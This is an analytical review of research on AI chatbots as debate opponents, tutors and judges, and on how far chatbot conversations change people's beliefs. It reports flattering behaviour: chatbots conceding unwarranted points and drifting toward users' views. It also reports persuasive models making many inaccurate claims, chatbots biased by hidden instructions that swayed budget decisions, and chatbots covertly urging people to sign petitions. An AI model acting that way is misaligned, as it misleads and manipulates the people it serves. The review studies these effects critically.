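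Some of this dislike may come from the label. In *On the Trust Towards LLMs and Peers as Debate Partners*, 117 students debated whether university canteens should serve only vegan meals. All of them argued with a language model, but the researchers told some that it was a fellow student. The key counterargument was written in advance, so its wording could not depend on the label. Students trusted their partner more when it was presented as a peer. Trust also fell after they debated a partner who opposed them.

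A student who trusts an AI opponent less might check its claims more carefully, or she might dismiss a good objection because "it's only a chatbot." *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people were more critical of a model's arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI had written them. That is a reaction to the source rather than the argument, which isn't what debate is meant to teach.

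Telling students how an AI partner was designed has a similar drawback. In *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 144 undergraduates prepared for debates with AI partners that disagreed with them. The design follows constructive controversy, a teaching method in which partners disagree to reach a better joint understanding rather than to win. One partner had only general instructions to do this, while the other had detailed rules that the system enforced throughout the conversation. Each student worked with both, and the half who were told how the partners were designed thought them less able than the other students did.

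Students also wanted different things from disagreement. Some cared most about staying in control and finishing efficiently, and they liked that the loosely instructed partner stopped objecting when they asked it to. Others wanted a challenge and preferred the strict partner, which they found better for their creativity.

A practice opponent that stops arguing whenever a student asks is pleasant but not much use, since real opponents keep arguing. However, a student who quits after ten minutes with a stricter opponent also gets little practice. A designer might let students choose the topic, pace and length of the round, but let the opponent keep raising objections.

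### Twenty-two students and a mistake about Kant

AI opponents and tutors can also be wrong. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, built a system in which models play famous philosophers and argue about the trolley problem. In that problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one.

The researchers randomly assigned 22 university students to four groups. Each student said whether they would pull the lever and why, read AI output, then answered again and took a quiz. The researchers scored the written reasons from 0 to 6 for range of perspectives, use of philosophical ideas and logical structure.

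| What students read | Students | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A plain chatbot (DeepSeek-V3) | 5 | +0.20 |
| One tutor that looked up philosophical texts (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 5 | +0.40 |
| A debate between two kinds of virtue ethics (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 7 | −0.29 |
| A debate between Kant and Aquinas on one side and the utilitarians Mill and Bentham on the other (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 5 | +2.20 |

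Masłowski and Chudziak describe the last result as an elevenfold improvement over the baselines. Five students gained 11 points in total, and the five with the plain chatbot gained 1. If the chatbot group had gained one point fewer, the ratio would have been undefined. They call the study a pilot, but they also say the size of the effect strongly suggests more than random variation, which groups of five can't support.

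The scoring also favoured the winning group. Students earned marks for covering several perspectives and using philosophical frameworks, and this group had just read four philosophers explain theirs. Repeating some of that material a few minutes later would raise a student's score even if the student's reasoning had not improved.

The most useful finding is that none of the students noticed when the single tutor presented Kant as defending the decision to pull the lever, which the researchers regard as contrary to his whole approach. The tutor had access to Kant's writings. Its readers also changed their minds about the lever more than any other group, although their reasons hardly improved.

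Five students missing one error is too little evidence to show how often students miss such errors. This one was also difficult to catch, because the students described their knowledge of philosophy as low to moderate, and some philosophers think that Kantian principles allow pulling the lever, since the one person's death is a side effect and not the means of saving the five. But beginners are the people who use tutors, and they are the least able to spot a confident misstatement. A human opponent who has read Kant might object to it.

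The system's own checks might also have missed the error. Masłowski and Chudziak counted keywords to check whether each philosopher stayed true to his doctrine. A speech by Kant passed if it contained at least two terms such as "duty" or "categorical imperative", so it would have passed even if it called pulling the lever a duty under the categorical imperative.

### Models as debate judges

Automatic scoring matters because a coach's feedback depends on its judgement, and wrong scores will lead students to practise the wrong things. PolyDebate turns its scores into coins after every turn. Yin and colleagues also mention a chatbot by Park and Seo that leads learners through evidence, warrants and rebuttals to assess their critical thinking.

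The largest test, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5, 152 of them by expert human debaters. Fifteen experienced people had already rated each speech. The best models agreed with an individual human rater about as well as human raters agreed with each other, and they ranked the speeches in a similar order.

Stronger models tended to score speeches lower than people did. Qwen-72B, a large open model, gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, an old model, about 1.5, nearly two points below the human average. So a model may be able to tell which of two speeches is better even when its individual scores are unreliable, and a student who gets 2 out of 5 can't tell whether she did badly or the model scored harshly.

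Models that were stronger in general were not always better judges. OpenAI's o3, then among the best reasoning models, matched people's rankings less well than some weaker models did. Newer models may have improved, but a school would need to check the one it uses.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches, and all five model judges rated these higher than the human experts' speeches. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so they may have been better, or the judges may simply favor their style. Either way, in a classroom that used such judges, a student who hands in a chatbot's speech could outscore one who wrote her own.

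An opening speech is also easier to judge than an exchange, where a judge has to follow which objections went unanswered. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, models that evaluated whole dialogues agreed with people barely more often than chance, and their scores for argument quality had no consistent relationship to their choice of winner. This casts doubt on using them to score rebuttals, the part of debate that trains dialectical reasoning.

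PolyDebate's judge did better on the narrower task of identifying weaknesses. On 100 samples with labelled weaknesses, it scored 85.9 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for a generic model. Using AI to point out weaknesses that students can check for themselves is safer than using it to award marks. Makridis argues for a similar approach in Education Next, in which AI flags missing evidence in a debate and the teacher decides how well each student performed.

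### What a sound trial would need

The table lists the studies that involved learners.

| Study and learners | What the AI did | Comparison | Outcome measured | Result | Model or tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang: 48 university students | Helped refine cases that students had built alone | The same students earlier | Confidence | 2.82, then 3.35 without AI, then 4.01 with it | Perplexity, ChatGPT, Mizou |
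| Nadan and colleagues: 50 school students | Taught, rebutted and gave feedback | None | Self-ratings | Up 1.32 and 2.11 points out of 7 | Debate Guru |
| Guo and colleagues: 44 university students | Suggested ideas and likely objections | A second class | Graded arguments | More claims, evidence and warrants | Argumate |
| *Enhance College Students’ Argumentation Skills and Critical Thinking through ChatGPT-assisted In-class Debates*: 60 university students | Assisted classroom debates | Ordinary debates, regular lessons | Essays, critical-thinking tests | Better counterarguments, no gain on the tests | ChatGPT |
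| Cassim and Yang: 32 university students | Coached students step by step | ChatGPT with a teacher's prompts | How fully students did each step | 67–93% against 43–78% | Customised ChatGPT |
| *The Battle of Wits*: 47 university students | Staged a debate to support writing | A single agent | Writing quality and time | Similar quality in less time | Several agents in debate roles |
| Brender and colleagues: 172 students on the course | Argued against students' answers | Classmates | Multiple-choice answers, enjoyment | No reliable difference in answers, less enjoyment | ArguBot |
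| *On the Trust Towards LLMs and Peers as Debate Partners*: 117 university students | Debated vegan canteen meals | The same model labelled as a peer | Trust, persuasion | Less trust in the machine | A language model |
| Tanprasert and colleagues: 144 undergraduates | Disagreed during debate preparation | Looser instructions; design disclosed or not | Engagement, argument quality, opinions of the AI | Preferences differed; disclosure lowered rated ability | Language-model agents |
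| Masłowski and Chudziak: 22 university students | Produced a debate or explanation to read | Other kinds of AI text | Written reasons, quiz | +2.20 with opposed philosophers | Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Yin and colleagues: 10 students | Opposed and judged learners | Game and web versions | Opinions | Positive | GPT-5.4 mini |

None of these studies reports how students did weeks later in a graded debate on a new motion, without AI. A sound trial would be designed around that test. A trained debater could play Ben and raise the same prepared objections against every student. One objection should deserve a concession and another should be plainly weak, so that graders can see whether students tell them apart. The graders would read transcripts without knowing how each student had practised.

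A good study would have three groups of students practise for equal time, one with an AI opponent, one with classmates, and one, the active control, with a chatbot that discusses the motion but never objects. Asking every student how confident they are just before the final debate would show whether practice with AI makes them better judges of their own ability or only more confident.

The trial also needs far more students than most of these studies had. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 175 students in each group. If researchers assign whole classes of 25 and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, that number grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, to nearly 600 students, or 24 classes, in each group. Because students practice with a chatbot on their own screens, researchers can avoid most of this increase by assigning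 students individually within classes.

People with no stake in the product should run the trial, report on students who drop out, and record exactly which model they used, since companies often replace models. They could also plant a few factual errors in the AI opponent's speeches, count how many students challenge them, and correct every error before the students leave.

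## Do people change their minds when a chatbot argues against them?

A practice opponent is meant to help a student defend her case better, but arguing with one may also change what she thinks. If Ana spends ten minutes debating free buses with a chatbot that takes Ben's side, she might adopt Ben's view, become a little less sure of her own, or not change her mind at all. Researchers have run experiments like this with tens of thousands of people, and at first sight the results conflict. In one, people's views hardly changed and the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. In others, a few minutes of chat weakened beliefs that many psychologists had thought evidence could not change.

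### A debate in which the chatbot gave way

Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave each of 266 American adults one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service or whether apps should be free to sell precise location data. They chose topics that people often meet in daily life and left out purely factual ones. Participants rated how far they agreed, wrote down their reasons, and then spent at least ten minutes on the opposing case. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

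- The first group read a statement of the opposing case and could look up more on the web.
- The second group debated a standard chatbot, which was GPT-4o with instructions to take the side opposite the participant's.
- The third group debated a personalised chatbot, which had the same instructions and also knew the participant's age, occupation, self-description, attitudes to AI and written reasons.

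Participants then rated the topic again on a nine-point scale, which was compressed to five points for the analysis. The researchers measured how far each person's rating had moved in either direction. To get a final rating for the chatbot, they had it state its position based on the conversation.

| Group | Average change in people's ratings | Average change in the chatbot's rating | Gap between person and chatbot, before and after |
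|---|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | None | Not applicable |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46, then 1.71 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54, then 1.65 |

People who debated a chatbot moved slightly more than people who read a statement, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The chatbots started near the far end of the scale and moved more than a point towards their users, so on average they finished closer to neutral without changing sides. The gap between user and chatbot narrowed in 133 of the 166 debates, and in 89 of those the chatbot moved more than the user.

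Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation increased the movement on both sides, but the evidence is weak. People in the two chatbot groups differed by only 0.06 in how far they moved. The chatbots themselves differed more (1.19 vs. 1.48), but judging by the published averages and spreads, that difference could also be chance. The paper also gives 259 as the number of people analysed, although its three groups add up to 249.

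Emotional appeals were the most common tactic people used on the chatbot, and 40% of them shifted its stance. Personal stories were rarer but also worked well. One participant, arguing for compulsory community service, wrote that they had done more service than anyone in their class while taking college courses and playing two sports, so anyone could make time. The chatbot replied that the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion for volunteering.

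The story of one energetic student who found the time is poor evidence that a classmate with an evening job could do the same, and a good opponent would have pointed this out. The chatbot built its reply on the participant's own example, so it is hardly surprising that the participant rated the reply as persuasive and ended up more convinced of their original view.

### Why a sycophantic opponent is poor practice

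Chatbots are probably sycophantic because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. This makes chatbots pleasant to use for most purposes but poor practice opponents.

Suppose Ana is arguing for free buses, and the chatbot tells her that the city needs the fare money to run more of them. She replies that her grandmother misses medical appointments because she can't afford the fare. A sycophantic chatbot calls this a powerful point and says that access to health care may well justify free travel. A determined opponent would ask why the city shouldn't give free passes to pensioners and keep charging everyone else. Ana would have to explain why everyone should travel free, rather than only those who need it, which is the hardest question for her side. The sycophantic chatbot never makes her answer it, and she may take its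 agreement as proof that her reply was good.

People don't seem to notice the full extent of the drift. When Jiang and colleagues asked participants how sycophantic the chatbot had been, the average answer was near the middle of a nine-point scale. Participants also judged how close the two positions had been at the start and at the end. In the standard group, they perceived a narrowing of about 29% of the scale, while the measured gap closed by about 44%.

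A chatbot that concedes isn't necessarily sycophantic, because some arguments deserve a concession. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have been too easily persuaded, more than it was trying to please. Their measure can't distinguish deserved concessions from unwarranted ones, though the reply about community service looks unwarranted. The result also fits the test of LFTutor, in which the basic tutor, running on the same model, usually conceded. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may hold their position better. Anyone building a practice opponent would still need to test it over a long argument, because a chatbot can oppose the user firmly at first and end up supporting the user's position.

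### Reading the other side and debating it

The finding that people hardly moved needs careful interpretation because the comparison group also read a statement against their view and could search for more. That group moved by 0.75 points. The experiment therefore measures what a debate adds to reading. It can't show how far the opposing arguments moved people, because no group answered the same question twice without seeing any arguments in between. Part of the 0.75-point shift is probably ordinary inconsistency in how people fill in scales.

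The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. After adjusting for topic, the researchers estimated that debating the standard chatbot added 0.12 of a point on a 1-to-5 scale, or about 3% of the scale's length. Given how widely people's changes varied, a study would need about 1,300 people in each group, rather than the roughly 83 in this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

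*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample, 76,977 British adults, which was enough to measure the difference reliably. It compared having a conversation with a model to reading a 200-word message written by the same model. The conversation moved people's opinions 2.9 points further on a 100-point scale with GPT-4o, and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. These results are compatible with the smaller study's unreliable difference of 3 points, although the two studies measured change differently, with the larger one counting only movement towards the model's side.

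Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, asked 83 people, mostly students, whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each participant discussed the question for five to ten rounds with one of three GPT-3.5 chatbots. One disagreed with everything the participant argued, another agreed with everything, and a balanced one gave an argument on each side. The researchers sorted each participant's position before and after the discussion into "support", "oppose" or "no clear stance", and counted how many people changed category.

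Among people who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their minds, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each group had fewer than 30 people and the gap amounts to about seven people. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant only before correcting for the three comparisons. The paper's summary table reports that the opposing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the agreeing one, but its detailed results report no significant difference.

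Oddly, a third of the people whose chatbot agreed with them also changed their position. Perhaps some found its arguments for their own side unconvincing, or the answer options were loose enough that people moved between "agree" and "not sure" without much thought. Either way, a fair amount of the change in every group had little to do with being argued against.

After the chat, each participant discussed the topic with a person who followed a script, disagreeing with them and then gradually moving towards consensus. Participants who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with this person, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing chatbot. Practising with an agreeable partner may therefore make people more agreeable towards a real opponent, though the researchers did not test whether it affected the quality of their arguments.

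Participants trusted the opposing chatbot less than the other two, as students did with machine opponents in the vegan canteen debates. One said it "changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Song and colleagues attribute such complaints to the chatbot's instructions to oppose whatever the participant believed, which made it switch sides whenever the participant did. But this participant described the chatbot coming to agree with them, which sounds more like sycophancy. It would be better to tell a practice opponent which side to defend than simply to tell it to disagree.

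### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that chatbots can change minds. The study recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. A model condensed this into one statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in conversation, addressing that person's evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was about as large two months later.

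Two years later, the same team tried to find out why. In two new experiments with 2,193 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, began with the original kind of conversation, which lowered the average rating by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second. People in the second experiment who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, dropped by only 1.4. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

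| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None (first experiment) | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| None (second experiment) | 14.6 |
| Chatbot sent one tailored message and did not converse (second experiment) | 11.8 |

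Only the chatbot without evidence or reasoning, which relied on stories and appeals to feeling, was clearly less persuasive. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so the debate format may still have had a small effect in either direction. But the result is evidence against the idea that people resist changing their minds as soon as they think of a conversation as a contest.

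Whether people think they are arguing with an AI or an expert also doesn't seem to matter much. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with an expert. In both cases, GPT-4o argued against their belief for two rounds. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other poorly supported ideas, such as pseudoscience, by about 5, and the label made no difference. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) also found a reduction, but concluded that the chatbots were less effective because people knew they were talking to an AI. The campaign group ADL reports that the same method reduced antisemitic conspiracy beliefs.

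Correcting a false belief is different from teaching someone to recognise the next one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% while they had the chatbot, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Their accuracy when judging items alone before talking to the chatbot did not reliably change over the month.

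Each of those tests had only four new items, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But the results don't show that a month of persuasive correction made people better at judging news for themselves. They probably didn't get much practice, because the chatbot gathered the evidence and drew the conclusion.

### Political opinions and budgets

Conspiracy theories are unusual debate topics because there is generally a right answer. Hackenburg and colleagues studied 707 British political issues on which reasonable people disagree. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular side, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

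Participants ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation, and those initially opposed to that side moved by 15.2 points. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4. Personalisation added less than half a point on average, which is another reason to doubt that it made much difference in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

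Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the most persuasive models were also less accurate under these instructions. When researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, too many for anyone to verify in nine minutes. Someone who changes their mind after such a conversation may have responded sensibly to evidence that was partly false.

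Chatbots can also influence people who aren't expecting an argument. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans worked with GPT-3.5 on two tasks. Hidden instructions made the chatbot lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They discussed their plan with the chatbot before making a final decision.

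Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as the safety of citizens or a fairer society. Because all four areas are worthy causes, a chatbot could sway the decision without lying, by talking more about some of them than others.

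In the other task, participants gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four-fifths of them began by asking the chatbot what the subject was. Participants' opinions mostly moved toward the chatbot's bias, except where they already leaned that way or where the neutral chatbot had the same effect. People forming a first opinion are easier to influence than people who have held one for years, so this result is weak evidence on whether a chatbot could change Ana's mind about buses.

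Just over half of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised its bias, but their views shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues warn that they had too few participants to be sure of this. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which describes a later experiment, reports however that people resist a chatbot more when they see it as politically biased and rate it as less persuasive (an effect of 0.31 standard deviations). The two results may be compatible, since knowing about a bias in advance could put people more on guard than noticing it partway through.

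### A few points on a 100-point scale

The table gives the size of each effect and how long it lasted.

| Study | Average effect of the opposing case | Compared with | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.12 to 0.18 on a five-point scale, not reliable | Reading an opposing statement | None |
| Song and colleagues | 59% changed position | 31% with a balanced chatbot | None |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief down about 20% | Chat about something else | Undiminished after two months |
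| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | 10.9 and 14.6 points out of 100 | 1.4 points after an unrelated chat (second experiment) | None |
| Boissin and colleagues | 10 points (conspiracy theories), 5 points (other beliefs) | The same people before the chat | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 9.4 points | No persuasive conversation | 36–42% left after a month |
| Fisher and colleagues | Up to 6.6 points of a budget | The same people's first plan | None |

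An average change in opinion can hide large differences between people. Suppose 100 people all rate their support for free public transport at 75 out of 100, and each then debates a chatbot that opposes it. Sixty of them don't change their rating. Twenty-five drop by 8 points, ten by 20, and five by 40. The drops total 25 × 8 + 10 × 20 + 5 × 40 = 600 points, so the average falls by 6, from 75 to 69.

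Chance alone would hardly ever produce a drop like this. The individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. Dividing that by the square root of the number of people gives the uncertainty in the average, 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point, so the true average drop is very likely between 4 and 8 points. Yet only the five people who fell by 40 points, to 35, have crossed the midpoint. The other 95 still support free transport.

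In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, average belief in a conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6, and 52 of the 315 people who started above the midpoint (16.5%) ended below it. In the second, the average fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 75 of 324 (23.1%) ended below the midpoint, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. So a chatbot can substantially weaken conspiracy beliefs and still leave more than three-quarters of believers thinking that the theory is more likely true than false.

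Counting the people who change sides can also misrepresent how much people reconsider. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, someone who moves from "agree" to "not sure" counts as having changed position, even if they needed little persuading, while someone who goes from complete certainty to mild agreement doesn't, though they have reconsidered far more. A careful study would report both the average shift and the share of people who crossed the middle of the scale.

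Small average shifts matter more for politics than for one person's reasoning, because a shift of a few points could decide a close vote if the people near the midpoint move. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the concern from opinions to behaviour, using experiments where chatbots tried to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim.

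### Facts and values

Evidence can settle whether the moon landings happened. Whether public transport should be free depends partly on facts, such as how much money fares bring in, and partly on values, such as how much the city should favour people on low wages over people who want a more frequent service. A chatbot can give Ana the figures on fares, but they don't determine how she should weigh the interests of those two groups.

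Political opinions moved by 9.4 points on average, about as much as conspiracy beliefs did in most of the experiments. One explanation is that political opinions also rest on factual assumptions. If Ana supports free buses because she thinks fares raise almost nothing, learning that they cover a third of the budget should change her mind even if her values stay the same. This would also explain why information persuaded people better than the appeals to their moral values that Hackenburg and colleagues tried.

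The effects may differ more in how long they last. The fall in conspiracy beliefs had not faded after two months, while more than half of the political shift had disappeared after one month. People keep hearing both sides of political issues, which could pull them back, whereas someone who has learned why the flag on the moon seemed to wave has less reason to stop believing the explanation. This is a guess, since the two experiments used different models, countries and questions.

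Beliefs that are part of someone's identity could be harder to shift. Interviewed in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin suggests that some beliefs may rest on factual misunderstandings while others are tied to identity or group loyalty. The evidence on this is thin so far. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, people who considered their theory very important to their worldview moved by 9.8 points and others by 14.7, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

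### Persuasion and debate

In the experiments with the largest effects, researchers instructed the model to persuade people, who had no case to prepare and nothing to gain by answering well. Much of the effect didn't even require a reply. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message achieved about 79% of what a full conversation did. This is useful for correcting false beliefs, but it also shows that people can change their beliefs substantially without doing much arguing themselves.

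In an open debate, each side has to answer the other, and either may concede. Ana looks for weaknesses in the chatbot's argument as she takes it in. This might make her less likely to accept a bad claim, but also less likely to accept a good one. The debate condition in *Just the Facts* doesn't show which effect is stronger, because the researchers only described the exchange differently and did not ask people to rebut anything.

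Ranking teaching chatbots by how far they shift opinions is therefore a mistake. The most persuasive one would be a fluent model that makes so many claims its listener has little time to test any of them. A chatbot that raises one strong objection and waits for an answer might be a good practice opponent even if the student's opinion never changes.

### Whether an unchanged stance is a failure

Suppose Ana rates her support for free transport at 80 both before and after a debate with a chatbot. If the chatbot raised an objection that she had never considered and couldn't answer, she should arguably be at least slightly less sure, and her unchanged rating would look like myside bias.

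Jiang and colleagues observed that participants' positions shifted more often early in the conversation and then settled, and that many ended where they had begun. They relied heavily on emotional appeals, which let them hold their positions without answering the objection. A person can defend a position to a chatbot this way over many messages without ever examining it.

Keeping one's view can be equally reasonable. Many people had probably already heard the usual arguments about everyday topics like community service, and hearing them again is no reason to change their minds. However, in *Just the Facts*, people who said they had met counterarguments before changed their beliefs about as much as people who hadn't, perhaps because the chatbot gave them new evidence. Still, on a question without a right answer, even a new objection can be too weak to outweigh the reasons on the other side.

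The design of the debate also supports this defence. The chatbot opposed whatever each participant believed, so if it had converted everyone, supporters and opponents of compulsory community service would have swapped sides and the group as a whole would have been no wiser. If a chatbot can talk people out of good positions as easily as bad ones, debating it tests only how easily they give in.

People can also rethink a position without changing their rating. Ana could accept Ben's point about full buses, decide to limit free travel to off-peak hours, and still rate it at 80.

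To tell whether people who kept their position had considered the opposing case or only repeated their own, researchers would have to look at their reasons. They could ask participants, before and after the debate, to write the strongest case for the other side and their best answer to it, and have graders score both without knowing who had debated a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues collected written reasons and confidence ratings at both points, but the study's analysis concentrated on the stance ratings and transcripts. Those written reasons could be graded too.

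## Arguing for your own side or for the other side

In most of the experiments so far, people defended what they already believed. In debate, a teacher or a tournament often assigns the sides, so Ana might have to argue that passengers should keep paying fares. Arguing on instruction for a side one disagrees with is called counter-attitudinal argument. It is an obvious exercise against myside bias, since she has to look for reasons she would normally neglect, and a chatbot can argue the opposite side.

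Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue for their own side or the other side, most of them with a chatbot. The study mainly tested whether people became less hostile to those who disagreed with them. Among people who used the chatbot, arguing for the other side worked worse than arguing for their own, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

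### Persuading yourself

The prediction came from research on self-persuasion, the idea that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they come up with the arguments themselves. If Ben tells Ana that free buses would leave less money for new routes, she can question his figures or his motives. If she has to make the case herself, she will choose reasons that seem strong to her, and she can't dismiss them by doubting someone else's motives. Zhu and colleagues also cite classroom experiments in which students who argued against their own view became less polarised.

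However, they cite another study in which the advantage of self-made arguments shrank as the arguments became harder to think of. Someone who has never heard a good case against postal voting may come up with a weak one and conclude that she was right to support it.

### A role-playing game with GPT-5.1

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They described the task as collecting opinions for AI training so that participants wouldn't guess its purpose. Each participant gave a view on one of four issues: postal voting, the policies of the CDC (the US public health agency), trade unions, or drilling for oil and gas. Participants then imagined being at a party and argued against an outspoken acquaintance, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

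Suppose Ana supports postal voting. The researchers would assign her either to her own side, defending postal voting against the chatbot, or to the other side, attacking it while the chatbot defended it.

The chatbot also either debated or discussed the topic with participants. In a debate, it opened in the style of "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In a discussion, it opened more like "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground, though it didn't have to give way. Some participants could also earn a £1 bonus for changing the chatbot's mind in a debate or pointing out its blind spots in a discussion. The researchers randomly assigned the side, the format and the bonus, which made eight versions of the conversation.

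Each conversation covered up to three sub-topics. On each, participants made an argument, answered the chatbot's reply and wrapped up. The chatbot asked for more when an answer was short or vague, and finished by commenting on the participant's arguments. The median conversation took about 16 minutes. Another 58 people wrote an essay without a chatbot, for their own side or the other one. Two weeks later, 350 of the 527 came back and did the same task on a new issue, such as the war in Ukraine or expanding the Supreme Court.

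The main outcome was the gap between how people rate those who agree with them on the issue and those who don't. If Ana gives supporters of postal voting 80 out of 100 and opponents 50, the gap is 30. If she later gives opponents 60, the gap narrows to 20. Political scientists call this kind of hostility affective polarisation, to distinguish it from disagreement about policy. The researchers also measured stance and two kinds of self-reported empathy. State empathy is how well people feel they understand the other side at that moment, and trait empathy is their general habit of seeing things from other people's point of view.

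### Own side against the chatbot

People who argued for their own side narrowed the gap in feelings more than people who argued for the other side (*d* = 0.21), and moved further towards the opposing position on the issue (0.20). Both effects are small, but the experiment was designed to detect this difference, with 469 people in the chatbot groups. Compared with before the conversation, people who argued for their own side narrowed the gap by 0.34 standard deviations in a debate and 0.27 in a discussion.

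The essay groups show what the chatbot added on each side. The differences are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Own side: chatbot compared with essay | Other side: chatbot compared with essay |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in feelings | Narrowed 0.33 more, not quite reliable | No reliable difference |
| Stance | Moved 0.43 further towards the opposing view | No reliable difference |
| State empathy | 0.74 higher | 0.53 lower |

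When Zhu and colleagues pooled people who argued for their own side with those who argued for the other, the chatbot groups did no better than the essay groups in reducing hostility or raising empathy. For empathy, the two sides had sizeable effects in opposite directions, 0.74 and −0.53, so the average of about 0.1 is far from the effect for either side.

The comparisons with essays are the weakest part of the study. If the 58 essay writers were split evenly, each side had about 29, enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The apparent extra fall in hostility when people argued their own side could easily be chance, and the study could have missed a modest benefit of the chatbot when they argued the other side. The essay writers also had no partner at all, human or AI. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a group that argues with other people, which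 would show whether an AI partner has any effect that a human one doesn't.

In one result unfavourable to the chatbot, support for democratic norms fell among people who argued for their own side with it, compared with those who wrote essays for their own side (0.35). This may be partly an artefact of the questionnaire, since 44% of the answers beforehand already gave the highest possible score and could not rise.

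### Why the other side was harder

The chatbot argued against whichever side people took, so those defending their own view were given a fluent case against it, much like the participants in the persuasion experiments, while those arguing for the other side were given a fluent defence of what they already believed. Someone who supports postal voting, writes two hesitant sentences against it and gets a polished reply may well feel that their view has been confirmed. Zhu and colleagues think this discouraged people from reconsidering their views as they might have done alone, which would explain why the essay writers arguing for the other side reported more empathy.

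So the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of arguing for one side or the other. Testing that would require a different chatbot, perhaps one that helped Ana build the case against postal voting by asking her questions, as a Socratic tutor does with an essay, and never rebutted her.

The researchers used a language model to classify the messages and found that 17.3% of those assigned to the other side had not argued against the chatbot. The main analysis still counted them, which is the right way to estimate the effect of a teacher setting the task, but it understates the effect on people who carry it out. If the 17.3% gained nothing, the average gain among the rest would be about 1.2 times the reported average. The results were similar when the researchers excluded these people, though less certain because there were fewer participants.

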